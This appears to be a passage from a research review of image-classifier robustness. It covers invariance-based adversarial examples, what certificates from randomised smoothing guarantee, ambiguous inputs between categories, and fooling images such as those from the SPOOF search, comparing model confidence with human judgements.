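A network this insensitive can still score well on the ordinary test because MNIST digits are centred and upright, and few resemble the altered ones. Tramèr and colleagues give the number of pixels brighter than one half as an example. In general this count is a poor guide to whether a digit is an 8, but in MNIST it predicts the label fairly well, and changes of 0.4 per pixel hardly alter it.

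They describe the effect with a simple model in which each input has two numbers. The first is +0.5 or −0.5 and determines the right category. The second is +1 or −1, and in the cleaned data it has the same sign as the first 99 per cent of the time. A classifier that uses only the second number is 99 per cent accurate, even against changes of up to 0.99. But a change slightly larger than 0.5 can reverse the sign of the first number and so change the right category. The second number is a shortcut, like the faint patterns of Ilyas and colleagues, but it is too hard to change rather than too easy.

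The later paper *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples* (Rauter, Nocker and colleagues, 2023) reported the same trade-off in a small network trained on MNIST. Training against adversarial examples raised accuracy on them from 0 to 88.9 per cent but lowered agreement with people on hand-altered digits from 80 to 57.9 per cent. Training on both kinds of altered digit at once gave 79 per cent accuracy and 71 per cent agreement. This reduced the trade-off, but the network still agreed with people less often than the ordinary network did.

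### Photographs and smaller radii

A change of 0.4 per pixel is more than ten times 8/255 (about 0.03), a common limit in work on photographs. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, argued that robustness and accuracy need not conflict for changes within that limit. In the CIFAR-10 training set, any two pictures of different categories differ by at least 0.212 in some colour value. If categories are at least 2r apart, a classifier that chooses the category of the nearest picture can be both accurate and constant within r of each picture, because a picture that changes by less than r remains closer to its own category than to any other.

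However, these distances are between pictures in the data set, and the nearest picture that people would call a deer may not be in any data set. In MNIST, Yang and colleagues measured a gap of at least 0.737 between training digits of different categories, yet hand-made changes of 0.4 altered the category 88 per cent of the time.

Researchers disagree about whether changes of up to 8/255 are small enough to preserve the category of a CIFAR-10 picture. Addepalli, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds*, treated changes of that size as imperceptible and expected some changes of 16/255 to alter the category. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, found that strong search methods limited to 8/255 fooled their best network on 2,629 of 10,000 test pictures.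 Three members of the team and the language model GPT-4 labelled the altered versions, and the team judged that 727 no longer fitted their original label. In 39 per cent of those, most of the people chose the same wrong label as the network, and the other pictures showed no clear object.

This evidence is limited because the three raters came from the same team and CIFAR-10 pictures are tiny. The network had changed its answer on all these pictures, so they are not invariance-based adversarial examples. But about 280 of them seemed to show another category. A network that kept its answer throughout the radius would get those wrong, and the usual test would still count it as perfectly robust.

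The clearest evidence for larger photographs comes from *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo, 2023), which tested much larger changes to ImageNet photographs, with a Euclidean length of up to 30, ten times a common radius for training networks to resist adversarial examples. Changes designed on a network trained this way stopped people from choosing the original category about 90 per cent of the time. Changes of the same length designed on an ordinary network had little effect on people.

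When the size of the change is not limited, networks can miss almost any change of category. Balasubramanian, Sriramanan and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models*, turned a photograph of a goose into one of a Scottish terrier while the network kept classifying it as a goose with high confidence. They moved the picture towards the terrier in steps, removing the part of each step that would change the loss and then making a small correction to keep the confidence up. The final pictures in such experiments differed from the real target photographs by only about 0.008 per colour value, so they were also ordinary adversarial examples when treated as small changes to those photographs.

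The same study found that training against adversarial examples made a ResNet-50 more invariant far beyond its training radius of 4/255. In regions between a photograph and two altered pictures, its average confidence in the original category was 0.83, compared with 0.56 for the ordinary version. The same training lowered a transformer's average from 0.68 to 0.59. Salvatore and colleagues found that more robust networks had smaller sets of confident inputs, which also suggests less invariance overall. None of these studies repeated the digit experiment on photographs at the radii now in use, so the trade-off is well established for digits but only plausible for photographs.

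Networks can also miss changes of meaning in data other than pictures. Gosch, Sturm and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning*, studied networks that classify points in a graph partly by their links to other points. They generated artificial graphs from known probabilities, so they could calculate exactly when adding or removing links made another category more likely. Every network they tested kept its answer past that threshold. They also proved that, for a point newly added to a graph, a classifier can be both optimally accurate and optimally robust if robustness covers only changes that preserve the category.

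### What a certificate guarantees

A common way to obtain a certificate is randomised smoothing, which adds random noise to a picture many times and takes the classifier's most frequent answer. If σ is the standard deviation of the noise, the answer stays the same for any change with a Euclidean length below

r = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)),

where p₁ is a lower bound on the frequency of the top answer and p₂ an upper bound on that of the runner-up. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. The bounds come from a finite number of noisy copies, so the guarantee holds with high probability, not with certainty.

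The formula does not include the right answer. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, illustrate this with a classifier that gives one fixed answer 75 per cent of the time, whatever the input. If the runner-up gets the other 25 per cent, then r = (σ/2) · (0.674 + 0.674) = 0.674σ. With σ = 0.5, every possible picture gets a certificate with a radius of about 0.34.

A certificate gives a distance from an input within which the model's answer cannot change. Cullen and colleagues stress that this answer may already be wrong, and that an adversarial example can have a certificate too. The guarantee covers only changes that are small by the chosen measure, so it may not cover a slight rotation of the picture.

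For every answer within the radius to be right, the original answer must be right and no change within the radius may alter the input's true category. The first condition can be checked on labelled test data, as for the 87 per cent of digits above. The second can safely be assumed when each colour value moves by only a step or two out of 255, but it is doubtful for some CIFAR-10 pictures at a radius of 8/255 and false for most handwritten digits at 0.4.

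## Inputs that lie between two categories

If you gradually turn a handwritten 1 into a 4, some of the shapes along the way could be either digit. A competent labeller would give each digit some probability, and so should a classifier that has learned what the two categories mean. Testing this requires inputs from between the categories, but researchers define these differently. Some blend two inputs, some look for inputs near a model's decision boundary, and others look for truly ambiguous inputs, such as the shapes between 1 and 4. The three kinds of input overlap much less than one might expect.

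### Near the boundary but not ambiguous

An adversarial change that stops partway can leave a clear photograph of a cat exactly on the boundary between cat and dog. Unaltered pictures can also be clear to people but close to a boundary. Weiss and colleagues ran an ordinary classifier on the 10,000 test digits of MNIST and ranked them by entropy,

H = −(p₁ log p₁ + … + p₁₀ log p₁₀),

where p₁ to p₁₀ are the probabilities that the classifier gives to the ten digits. Entropy is zero when one digit gets all the probability and highest when all ten get the same. Among the 300 pictures with the highest entropy, Weiss and colleagues found only 18 that looked potentially ambiguous. Some of the others showed no valid digit, and some showed an ordinary digit to which the classifier failed to give a high probability. The researchers picked the 18 themselves, and another reader might have picked 10 or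 40. Even so, most of the classifier's uncertainty would have had some cause other than ambiguity.

In *BAYES-TREX*, Booth, Zhou and colleagues (2021) searched beyond the test set. They trained a generative model to produce new digits or small pictures of clothes, then searched its typical outputs for pictures that a classifier scored at about 0.5 for each of two chosen categories. They note that a person could easily classify some of these pictures. For the digits 0 and 7, they found no picture with evenly split scores.

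Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) made a much larger comparison with people in *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs*. They used a diffusion model, which produces a picture by removing noise step by step, and pushed each picture towards a boundary as it formed. In one version, a single classifier had to give a probability of more than 0.4 to each of two digits. In the other, two classifiers had to give different answers, each with a confidence above 0.9. Another network, trained on people's judgements, steered the process away from shapes that nobody would call a digit.

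Then 246 people named the digits in 19,943 of these pictures, with about six answers per picture. On about half of the pictures they hardly disagreed. For one classifier, a small version of VGG, the rank correlation between its entropy and the entropy of people's answers was only 0.08, where 1 means the two measures put the pictures in the same order and 0 means the orders are unrelated.

How often people disagreed depended on the pair of digits. Wei and colleagues counted a picture as a success if at least 80 per cent of the answers named one of the two intended digits and each digit got at least 10 per cent. More than 35 per cent of the pictures succeeded for 1 and 7, 1 and 2, and 4 and 9, but fewer than 3 per cent did for 1 and 8, 2 and 9, and 7 and 8. Even this test was lenient, because with six answers, one dissenting vote could meet the 10 per cent condition. A program can find a classifier's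 boundary between 7 and 8, but people rarely find the shapes there ambiguous.

*An Ambiguity Measure for Recognizing the Unknowns in Deep Learning* (Yousefzadeh, 2023) defines ambiguity by where an input lies relative to a model's own boundaries and training examples. Such a measure may help predict the model's errors, but it cannot establish whether the input itself supports two answers. In a good classifier, the two kinds of ambiguity should largely coincide. If ambiguous inputs separate two categories, the boundary should run through them. Weiss and colleagues point out that if the boundary runs elsewhere, the model misclassifies the clear inputs between it and the ambiguous ones.

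### How researchers make in-between inputs

The simplest blend is a weighted average of two pictures, pixel by pixel:

x̃ = λx₁ + (1 − λ)x₂,

where λ, between 0 and 1, is the share of the first picture. The result looks like a double exposure. Developers sometimes train classifiers on such blends, with the labels mixed in the same proportions, which assumes that an equal blend of a horse and a ship is half horse and half ship.

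Collins, Bhatt and colleagues (2022), in *Human-in-the-Loop Mixup*, checked this assumption with blends of CIFAR-10 pictures. They told 81 people which two categories each blend contained and asked them to estimate the proportions. For equal blends, the typical answer was about half. As the true proportions varied, the answers followed an S-shaped curve instead of a straight line, as earlier research on how people perceive categories would predict. Answers for individual blends could be far from the average. People judged one equal blend of a bird and a cat to be 99 per cent bird, and one of a car and a bird to be 87 per cent car.

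In a small follow-up, eight people judged 100 blends without knowing which categories had been blended. They assigned 38.3 per cent of the probability to categories in neither source picture. Part of that share comes from the scoring, which spread some probability over every category a person had not ruled out, and the pictures were only 32 pixels wide. Still, the result is a good reason not to assume that a blend of two things looks like something between them.

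Weiss and colleagues wanted single shapes that support two readings, so their method, AmbiGuess, mixes pictures in compressed form. It uses autoencoders, which consist of an encoder that compresses a picture into a few numbers and a decoder that rebuilds the picture from them. The possible values of those numbers form the latent space, and every point in it decodes to some picture. A straight path from the region of the 0s to the region of the 7s gives a gradual transformation, but in an ordinary autoencoder it may pass through the 4s on the way. The steps of AmbiGuess avoid this:

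1. Train separate autoencoders for each pair of categories, so that no third category can get in the way.
2. Choose two well-separated clusters in the latent space, one per category, for instance around (−3, 0) and (3, 0). Train another network, the discriminator, to tell encoded pictures from random points in these clusters, and train the encoder to fool it. The encoder then learns to place the pictures in the clusters and leave the space between them almost empty.
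3. Divide that space into a grid and keep the cells whose centres the discriminator rates about equally for both categories. Favour cells where a small step changes the decoded picture a lot, since these give more varied results.
4. Pick random points in the chosen cells and decode them. The discriminator's ratings for the two categories, scaled to sum to 1, serve as the label.
5. Discard any picture whose two probabilities differ by more than 0.25, or by more than 0.4 if the picture is meant for training.

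The method does not depend on the classifier that will later be tested on the pictures. Pictures for an earlier collection of ambiguous digits were selected with techniques for predicting a model's errors, and 37 per cent of them had a label that allowed only one digit.

However, the labels in AmbiGuess come from a network, and no panel of people checked them. Weiss and colleagues looked through 300 digits and 300 pictures of clothes. They judged few of the digits to be clearly bad, but one meant to be either 0 or 1 was plainly a 0 with a faint line inside it. The pictures of clothes mostly showed two garments overlaid, because few pairs of garments have a realistic shape between them. Outside the dataset, too, some pairs of categories are more likely than others to have ambiguous cases between them. A vehicle can be hard to place between a pick-up and an SUV, but it is difficult to imagine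 one between an SUV and a bicycle.

Classifiers trained on ordinary digits ranked the two intended digits first and second for only 32 per cent of the AmbiGuess test pictures, averaged over four network designs. Adding similar pictures to the training set raised the figure to 95 per cent and lowered accuracy on ordinary digits by less than half a percentage point. The networks could therefore represent this kind of ambiguity. The 32 per cent figure does not prove that the original classifiers failed to detect it, because the pictures also differed from their training data.

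Researchers can use text-to-image models to mix descriptions instead of pictures. Such a model turns a prompt into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and generates a picture to match. In *Probing Human–Machine Perceptual Alignment with Semantically Ambiguous Images*, Hu, DuTell and colleagues (2026) averaged the embeddings of "a duck" and "a rabbit" with different weights and gave the results to a diffusion model. It produced animals with features of both, like the old drawing that people can see as either a duck or a rabbit.

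### How steeply the answer changes

Each of these methods gives a path from one category to another. Let α be the position on the path, from 0 for a pure duck to 1 for a pure rabbit. If a classifier has only these two categories and the difference between its scores changes evenly along the path, softmax gives "rabbit" the probability

P(α) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(α − α₀))),

where α₀ is the point at which both categories are equally likely and β sets how steep the change is.

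P reaches 0.9 when β(α − α₀) = ln 9, or about 2.197, and 0.1 at the same distance on the other side of α₀. The band in which P lies between 0.1 and 0.9 therefore has width 2 × 2.197 / β = 4.39 / β. It covers 0.44 of the path with β = 10 and 0.11 with β = 40, so in the second case the classifier gives a confident answer on almost nine tenths of the path.

The right width depends on how much the categories overlap. Metzner, Schilling and colleagues (2022), in *Classification at the Accuracy Limit*, show that overlap limits the accuracy of any classifier. When all categories are equally common, the ideal classifier gives category j the probability

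p(x | j) / (p(x | 1) + … + p(x | K)),

where p(x | j) measures how often category j produces inputs like x and K is the number of categories. Suppose two categories form round clouds with normally distributed values, the same spread σ, and centres a distance d apart. Along the line between the centres, the ideal probability is then exactly the curve above, with β = (d/σ)².

In one of Metzner and colleagues' examples, d equals σ, so β = 1. Even an input at the centre of one cloud should get a probability of only 0.62 for that cloud's category. No classifier can exceed about 69 per cent accuracy on these data, and three very different ones all reached that limit. If d is 4σ, the limit rises to 97.7 per cent, the ideal β is 16, and the band covers 0.27 of the path. A steep curve is therefore a fault only if it is steeper than the ideal curve for that amount of overlap.

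Training on single labels can easily push β too high. Suppose a picture lies at α = 0.6, with α₀ = 0.5, and a competent labeller would give "rabbit" a probability of 0.7. If the training label is this probability, the loss is lowest when P = 0.7, which requires β × 0.1 = ln(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.847, so β is about 8.5. If the label is just "rabbit", the loss is −ln P, which falls from 0.36 at β = 8.5 to 0.018 at β = 40 and keeps falling as β grows. Clear pictures at the ends of the path also push β up, because once the model classifies them correctly, doubling all its scores doubles β and lowers their loss further.

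Single labels don't always have this effect. If the training set contained many pictures like the one at 0.6, and 30 per cent of them were labelled "duck", the average loss would again be lowest at P = 0.7. But many data sets contain few ambiguous pictures, majority voting discards the minority's answer, and a large network can memorise the exceptions that remain. Weight decay and a short training run also keep β down, but neither uses information about which pictures are ambiguous.

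### Ducks and rabbits

Hu and colleagues fitted such curves to the answers of people and classifiers on the same 300 pictures. They made ten pictures, each from a different random starting point, for every combination of five values of α from 0.3 to 0.7 and six settings of the guidance scale, which controls how strongly the text steers the generator. The analysis included 19 people, who saw each picture for half a second and then chose "duck" or "rabbit". The eight classifiers were ImageNet models ranging from AlexNet to ViT and ConvNeXt. Hu and colleagues averaged each classifier's probabilities over two categories of duck and over three of rabbit or hare, then scaled the two averages to sum to 1.

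People switched from "duck" to "rabbit" close to the middle of the path, with an average α₀ between 0.47 and 0.49 depending on the guidance scale. The classifiers switched earlier, between 0.36 and 0.46. Seven of the eight also had a steeper slope than people at every guidance scale. At the highest scale, the slope at α₀ (roughly β/4) was 6.8 for people and between 8.5 and 9.0 for those seven classifiers, so the band of uncertainty covered about 0.16 of the path for people and 0.12 to 0.13 for the classifiers. AlexNet, the oldest design, had a shallower slope than people at the two highest scales.

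The difference in steepness is therefore modest, and the shift in the boundary can matter more. At a guidance scale of 7.5 and α = 0.45, the probability of "rabbit" is 0.32 on a curve with the average human values (α₀ = 0.480 and a slope of 6.37) and 0.73 on one with the values for ResNet-50 (0.419 and 7.92). Most people would answer "duck" for such pictures, while the classifier favours "rabbit".

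On 120 generated pictures of pure ducks and pure rabbits, seven classifiers made no mistakes and AlexNet made one, so difficulty with generated pictures in general does not explain the shift. Hu and colleagues leave open whether it comes from the classifiers' training or from the generated pictures. Their scoring may also contribute. It includes only two duck categories, drake and red-breasted merganser. If a hybrid resembles some other bird, a classifier could assign probability to categories that the calculation ignores, which would favour "rabbit".

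Hu and colleagues repeated the experiment with 20 participants, using elephants in place of ducks. The classifiers' boundaries were again mostly further from the middle than people's, but the shifts were smaller. At the highest guidance scale, five of the eight classifiers had a shallower slope than people. So whether classifiers switch more abruptly than people depends on the categories and on how the pictures are made.

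These curves also show little about any single picture, because each point averages over different pictures with the same α. A gradual curve could mean that people were unsure about every picture, or that they were sure each time but saw a duck in some and a rabbit in others. Comparing several people's answers to the same picture would distinguish these cases.

### Where people divide and models agree

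Singh and Pakrashi (2026), in *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?*, compared people and models picture by picture, using two collections in which several people had labelled each test picture. CIFAR-10H has about 51 votes for each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test pictures. FER+ has up to ten votes for each of 3,572 faces, which people sorted by expression into eight categories, such as sadness, fear and contempt. For each collection, they fine-tuned eight networks from three families, designed between 2015 and 2019. They counted how often all the people agreed and how often all the networks did.

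| | CIFAR-10H | FER+ |
|---|---|---|
| People and networks both unanimous | 33.1% | 22.8% |
| People unanimous, networks divided | 2.6% | 5.2% |
| People divided, networks unanimous | 50.4% | 33.5% |
| People and networks both divided | 13.9% | 38.5% |

Singh and Pakrashi focus on the third row because a system that used agreement between models as a sign of safety would treat those pictures as safe. But 51 people are much less likely to be unanimous than eight networks. Suppose that no picture was ambiguous and that each person and network independently gave a wrong answer 2 per cent of the time. The people would all agree on 0.98⁵¹, or 36 per cent, of the pictures, and the networks on 0.98⁸, or 85 per cent. The measured figures were 35.7 and 83.5 per cent. Under these assumptions, the networks would be unanimous and the people divided on 55 per cent of the pictures, slightly more than the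 50.4 per cent in the table.

People mostly confused related categories, such as cats with dogs and deer with horses, so the real votes are not independent slips. The networks were also unanimous on only 78 per cent of the pictures that divided people, compared with 93 per cent of those people agreed on. Some CIFAR-10H pictures must therefore be ambiguous, but the figure of 50.4 per cent is almost no help in estimating how many.

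The result for faces is more reliable because the two panels are nearly the same size, with ten people and eight networks. The people were unanimous on 28 per cent of the faces. If the networks had disagreed as readily as people, and independently of each other, they would have been unanimous on about 36 per cent, but they were unanimous on 56 per cent. Part of this gap is expected, since networks that learn from the same pictures and labels are hardly independent.

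Agreement between networks is also not necessarily an error. If a face is sad with a probability of 0.6 and neutral with a probability of 0.4, eight perfect networks would all choose "sad". In the FER+ cases where people disagreed but the networks agreed, the networks chose the same label as most people for 1,092 of 1,195 faces. In the corresponding CIFAR-10H cases, they did so for 5,036 of 5,044 pictures.

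Correlations are a fairer test because they use each network's probabilities, not just its top answer. Singh and Pakrashi compared each network's confidence and entropy with the entropy of the human votes. The absolute rank correlations ranged from 0.24 to 0.35 on CIFAR-10H and from 0.41 to 0.55 on FER+. Averaging over all eight networks improved them slightly at most.

Stray votes limit these correlations too. On pictures where the networks' average confidence exceeded 0.95, human disagreement, measured as entropy on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged 0.057 on CIFAR-10H and 0.156 on FER+. The FER+ figure corresponds to one dissenting vote in ten, and the CIFAR-10H figure falls between one and two dissenting votes in 51. Some of those votes were probably slips, which a model should not reproduce. The faces are better evidence because people disagree about them more, and on them the networks' uncertainty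 followed human disagreement only moderately well.

Singh and Pakrashi attribute the mismatch to training on single labels, but they did not train any networks on the full votes for comparison. Wei and colleagues did something close to this by training VGG on people's answers to the boundary digits as well as on ordinary digits. The correlation between VGG's entropy and people's rose from 0.08 to 0.74, with no loss of accuracy on ordinary digits. The training also exposed VGG to boundary digits, so the human answers may not account for the whole improvement.

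### What a good answer would be

The probabilities a classifier gives an ambiguous input matter even when its top answer is correct. Suppose that missing a tumour is ten times as bad as ordering an unnecessary further test. The test is then worth ordering whenever the probability of a tumour exceeds 1/11, or about 0.09. A patient whose scan has a true probability of 0.3 should therefore have the test. A classifier with β = 40 where 8.5 would be right gives the same top answer as the ideal classifier, "no tumour", but it puts the probability of a tumour at 0.018, so the patient goes without the test.

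Vote shares only approximate the ideal probabilities, because they include accidental answers and average over people who may consistently answer differently from each other. When Wei and colleagues adapted a separate network to each participant, each one predicted its participant's answers about 5 percentage points better than the shared network did. So an even split can mean that every reader is unsure, or that half of them clearly see a 3 and the other half a 5.

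Many blends call for a different kind of answer. If a double exposure shows both a horse and a ship, the right answer is "both". If the overlay is an unrecognisable smear, the labeller would say that it has no category. A softmax classifier can express neither answer, and 0.5 for each category would suggest a single object that could be either. The classifier could also give that output for a clear picture of a horse that happens to lie on its decision boundary. A user needs to tell these cases apart because a second photograph or a further test may resolve an ambiguous input, whereas the clear horse needs a better classifier or a person to look at it.

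## Confident answers to inputs unlike anything in training

A classifier has to divide all the probability among its categories, even for a picture of coloured static. It could split the probability evenly, giving each of 1,000 categories 0.001, and a user could then tell that the network had found no match. This safeguard fails for fooling images, which are unrecognisable pictures that a network labels with high confidence.

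### Evolving a picture for each category

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2015), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, made the first fooling images with an evolutionary algorithm, which tries random changes and keeps those that help. For each category, their program stored the picture that had received the network's highest confidence so far. At every step, it copied a stored picture, changed the copy at random and ran the network on it. If the network gave the copy higher confidence in some category than it had given that category's stored picture, the copy replaced the stored picture. The search needs the network's outputs but not its gradients.

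In one version, the program started from random noise and stored each colour value separately, so its pictures still looked like TV static. In the other, it stored a small network that computes each pixel's colour from its position, like the one that draws the Picbreeder skull. A single change to such a network affects the whole picture, so the pictures tend to contain symmetrical and repeated patterns.

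Both versions easily fooled LeNet, a small network for handwritten digits. Within 200 generations, its median confidence was 99.99 per cent for pictures that looked nothing like digits. AlexNet, trained on ImageNet, was harder to fool. After 20,000 generations, its median confidence for static was only 21.6 per cent, although its confidence passed 99 per cent for 45 of the 1,000 categories. For patterns, its median confidence was 88.1 per cent after 5,000 generations.

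Many of the patterns contained something typical of the category. The "starfish" picture had the orange of a starfish and the blue of water, "baseball" had red stitching on white, and "remote control" had a grid of buttons. A picture could get a high confidence score with only the features that distinguish its category from the others, even if it lacked other parts of the object. When Nguyen and colleagues removed some of the repeated elements, confidence often fell slightly, so the repetition had raised it. This fits Goertzel's hypothesis that networks lack an internal grammar of parts and their arrangement.

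Separately trained networks shared some of these weaknesses. Two ImageNet networks that differed only in their random starting values gave the same label to 64.4 per cent of the pictures evolved on one of them. But both networks gave at least 99 per cent confidence to only 6.1 per cent of the pictures, so many of them were tailored to one network.

Nguyen and colleagues also tried to fix the problem by adding the fooling images to the training data as an extra category. On digits, they repeated this until they had trained 15 networks. Newly evolved images still fooled the last one with a median confidence of 99.15 per cent, although fooling images made up a quarter of its training set. On ImageNet, a single round of retraining with patterned images cut the median confidence from 88.1 to 11.7 per cent. But the retrained network also put 45 of 70 recognisable Picbreeder pictures into the fooling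 category. It had apparently learned to detect the style of pictures that such programs draw rather than whether a picture is recognisable.

### Confidence that grows with distance

Nguyen and colleagues suggested that a classifier gives each category a much larger region of the input space than the training examples occupy. An input can then lie far from every example and every decision boundary. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves a stronger result for ReLU networks, which are piecewise linear.

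Such a network has only finitely many linear regions. Now take an input x and stretch it by a growing factor α. The regions are convex, so a straight path that leaves one never returns to it. Since there are finitely many regions, the path must eventually stay in one of them for good. From then on, the score of category k is

f_k(αx) = α(v_k · x) + a_k,

where v_k holds that region's weights for the category and a_k is its constant. The category with the largest v_k · x gains on all the others in proportion to α, while the constants stay fixed. The confidence in that category therefore approaches 1.

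A minimal example is a network with one input number x and two category scores, 2x and −x. The first score exceeds the second by 3x, so the first category's probability is 1/(1 + e^(−3x)). This is 0.953 at x = 1, and at x = 10 it differs from 1 by less than one part in ten trillion. At x = −10, the second category gets that same probability. The network gives these probabilities whether or not any training example lay near 10 or −10.

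The theorem requires that no two categories have identical weights in any region, because identical weights would keep their scores a fixed distance apart. Hein and colleagues think an ordinary trained network will almost always meet this condition. The result holds for almost every direction; the exceptions are those in which two leading categories tie exactly. It covers convolutional networks with ReLU but not transformers, which are not piecewise linear.

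Whether a classifier is highly confident far from its training examples depends on its design. In a radial basis function network, each training example xₗ adds a weight times e^(−γ‖x − xₗ‖²) to each category's score, where γ sets how quickly the term fades with distance. Far from all the examples, every score is close to zero, so the probabilities are nearly equal. Hein and colleagues calculated the distance needed. For example, with ten categories, γ = 1, and weights that differ by at most 10 in total between any two categories, every probability lies between 0.09 and 0.11 once the nearest training example is at least 2.16 units away.

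### Why pictures need another argument

Colour values must lie between 0 and 1, so an image can be scaled up only so far. If its brightest value is 0.8, for example, it can be multiplied by at most 1.25. Hein and colleagues note that their theorem therefore does not apply directly to images. Fooling images lie within the permitted range, so something else must explain them.

The large number of dimensions is probably part of the explanation. A picture with 150,528 colour values, each between 0 and 1, is a point in a box whose sides have length 1 but whose opposite corners are about 388 apart. Suppose that, near a black picture, a category's lead over the others is roughly a weighted sum of the colour values, and that 2,000 of the values have a weight of 0.01. Raising those values from 0 to 0.5 increases the lead by 2,000 × 0.01 × 0.5 = 10. If all 1,000 category scores start equal, confidence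 in that category rises from 0.001 to e¹⁰/(e¹⁰ + 999), or 0.957, although only 1.3 per cent of the values have changed.

Small contributions add up here as they do in adversarial examples, but a blank picture contains no object, so they don't have to outweigh an object's score. Salvatore and colleagues found that confident answers lie close to random noise, which also suggests that such answers are common throughout the box.

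### Starting from a blank picture

Gupta, Adami and Dolson (2025), in *SPOOF*, showed that a very simple search is enough. It works as follows:

1. Start with a black picture and choose a target category.
2. Pick one colour value at random and replace it with a random number between 0 and 1.
3. Keep the change if it raises the network's confidence in the target, and undo it otherwise.
4. Repeat until the network has evaluated 50,000 changes.

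They ran this for all 1,000 ImageNet categories on three networks.

| Network | Median confidence | Mean confidence | Pixels changed (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet (2012) | 96.9% | 75.4% | 2.35% |
| ResNet-50 (2015) | 98.0% | 79.5% | 1.25% |
| ViT-B/16 (2020) | 99.6% | 99.4% | 3.62% |

The pictures look almost blank. For the two convolutional networks, the mean is far below the median because the search did poorly on a minority of categories. On the transformer, ViT-B/16, the search succeeded in almost every category, and the median passed 95 per cent after 13,700 attempts. These designs were five to thirteen years old at the time of the experiment, so the table is weak evidence about the best classifiers of 2025.

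Gupta and colleagues also repeated the older evolutionary experiments. AlexNet's median confidence on static was 25.9 per cent after the original 8,000 attempts per category, close to the original result, but rose to 99.9 per cent after 50,000. AlexNet therefore seemed to resist static in 2014 mostly because the search stopped too early.

Their retraining test is less conclusive. They added fooling images as a 1,001st category but retrained only the last layer of each network, so the underlying features stayed the same. They also allowed SPOOF 150,000 attempts instead of 50,000. The medians were 97.2 per cent for AlexNet, 99.7 for ResNet-50 and almost 100 for ViT-B/16. Retraining did not stop a longer search from succeeding, but these figures don't show how much harder it made the search.

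The evolutionary methods allow a fairer comparison because they used the same number of attempts before and after retraining. With patterned images, the median fell from 90.8 to 84.0 per cent on AlexNet and from 79.5 to 75.4 on ViT-B/16, but rose from 51.6 to 60.1 on ResNet-50. With static, the median fell from 79.5 to 2.6 per cent on ResNet-50, but there was no similar drop on the other two networks. Retraining only the last layer is therefore an unreliable defence. The older ImageNet result, which came from training a new network on the enlarged data, suggests that retraining every layer might work better.

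### Nearly blank pictures and newer models

Much of the same team then tested newer image models. In *Nearly Blank Images, High Semantic Similarity*, Gupta, Pandya and colleagues (2026) ran almost the same search on CLIP and on DINOv3, a 2025 model that learned from pictures without captions. Both models turn a picture into a list of numbers, and the similarity between two lists indicates how well their contents match. For CLIP, the search aimed for similarity to a caption such as "a photo of a goldfish", and for DINOv3, to the average of 50 real photographs of a category. It therefore measured how well a picture matched a target rather than how confident a classifier was.

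Starting from white, the search changed 0.29 per cent of the colour values on average for CLIP and 0.61 per cent for DINOv3. The intended target was then the best match among 1,000 for 94.1 per cent of the pictures in CLIP and 85.8 per cent in DINOv3. In CLIP, the nearly blank pictures had a higher average similarity to the captions (0.33) than real photographs of the same categories did (0.27). Larger versions of DINOv3 were harder to fool, with a success rate of 72.5 per cent for the largest version tested and 96.5 per cent for the smallest.

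This could affect image search. Gupta and colleagues added 1,000 of the pictures, one per category, to ImageNet's 1.28 million training photographs and used CLIP to search the collection by caption. For 32.1 per cent of the captions, the top result was the nearly blank picture made for the caption's category. BiomedCLIP, a version for medical images, had a similar weakness. For 91.2 per cent of 500 chest X-rays, it rated a nearly blank picture made for the X-ray's radiology report as a better match for that report than the X-ray itself.

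However, a picture made for one version of CLIP worked poorly even on other versions, and compressing, cropping or blurring it often ruined it. Such pictures are therefore unlikely to arise by accident, and an attacker would need access to the target model's scores to make them. In one example, the researchers gave one of them to the vision-language model Qwen3-VL-8B as if it were an X-ray, and the output described a black image with no diagnostic content.

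One picture can also match many captions. *Fooling Contrastive Language-Image Pre-trained Models with CLIPMasterPrints* (2023) describes pictures that were each optimised to match 25 ImageNet categories at once. For almost all 25, CLIP scored the best of these pictures as a better match than any real photograph of that category in the test set.

### Photographs of things that are not on the list

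Ordinary photographs can cause the same error. For *Natural Adversarial Examples*, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) took the larger collection that the 1,000 standard ImageNet categories come from and removed those categories. From the remaining photographs, they kept those that ResNet-50 confidently assigned to a category it was trained on, and selected 2,000 by hand. The resulting test set, ImageNet-O, includes pictures of verdigris, the green coating on old copper, and of the photosphere, the visible surface of the Sun.

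Hendrycks and colleagues then checked whether other networks were less confident on these pictures than on ordinary ones. They scored how well each network's confidence separated the two groups. A random ranking would score about 16.7 per cent and a perfect one 100 per cent. The networks scored between 16 and about 21 per cent, with larger networks doing slightly better. Because the pictures were selected using ResNet-50's errors, the result doesn't show how often networks are confident about unknown objects, but it does show that different networks make many of the same errors.

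*Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) reports a much better score on ImageNet-O, but for a network that had also trained on the larger collection that supplied the test's photographs. Hendrycks and colleagues had warned that such training makes the test trivial. The paper tested the network, a large transformer called EVA02-L, with 21 methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs, each set to accept 95 per cent of ordinary ImageNet pictures. The best method wrongly accepted 18.0 per cent of ImageNet-O.

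Some of the remaining errors come from mistakes in ImageNet-O itself. *In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023) examined 400 of its pictures and found that 20.2 per cent of the clear cases showed something from the 1,000 categories. A perfect detector with the same setting should accept about 95 per cent of those pictures, or about 19 per cent of the whole set. EVA02-L's 18.0 per cent is therefore about as low as a sound score can be, so ImageNet-O is no longer much use for measuring progress.

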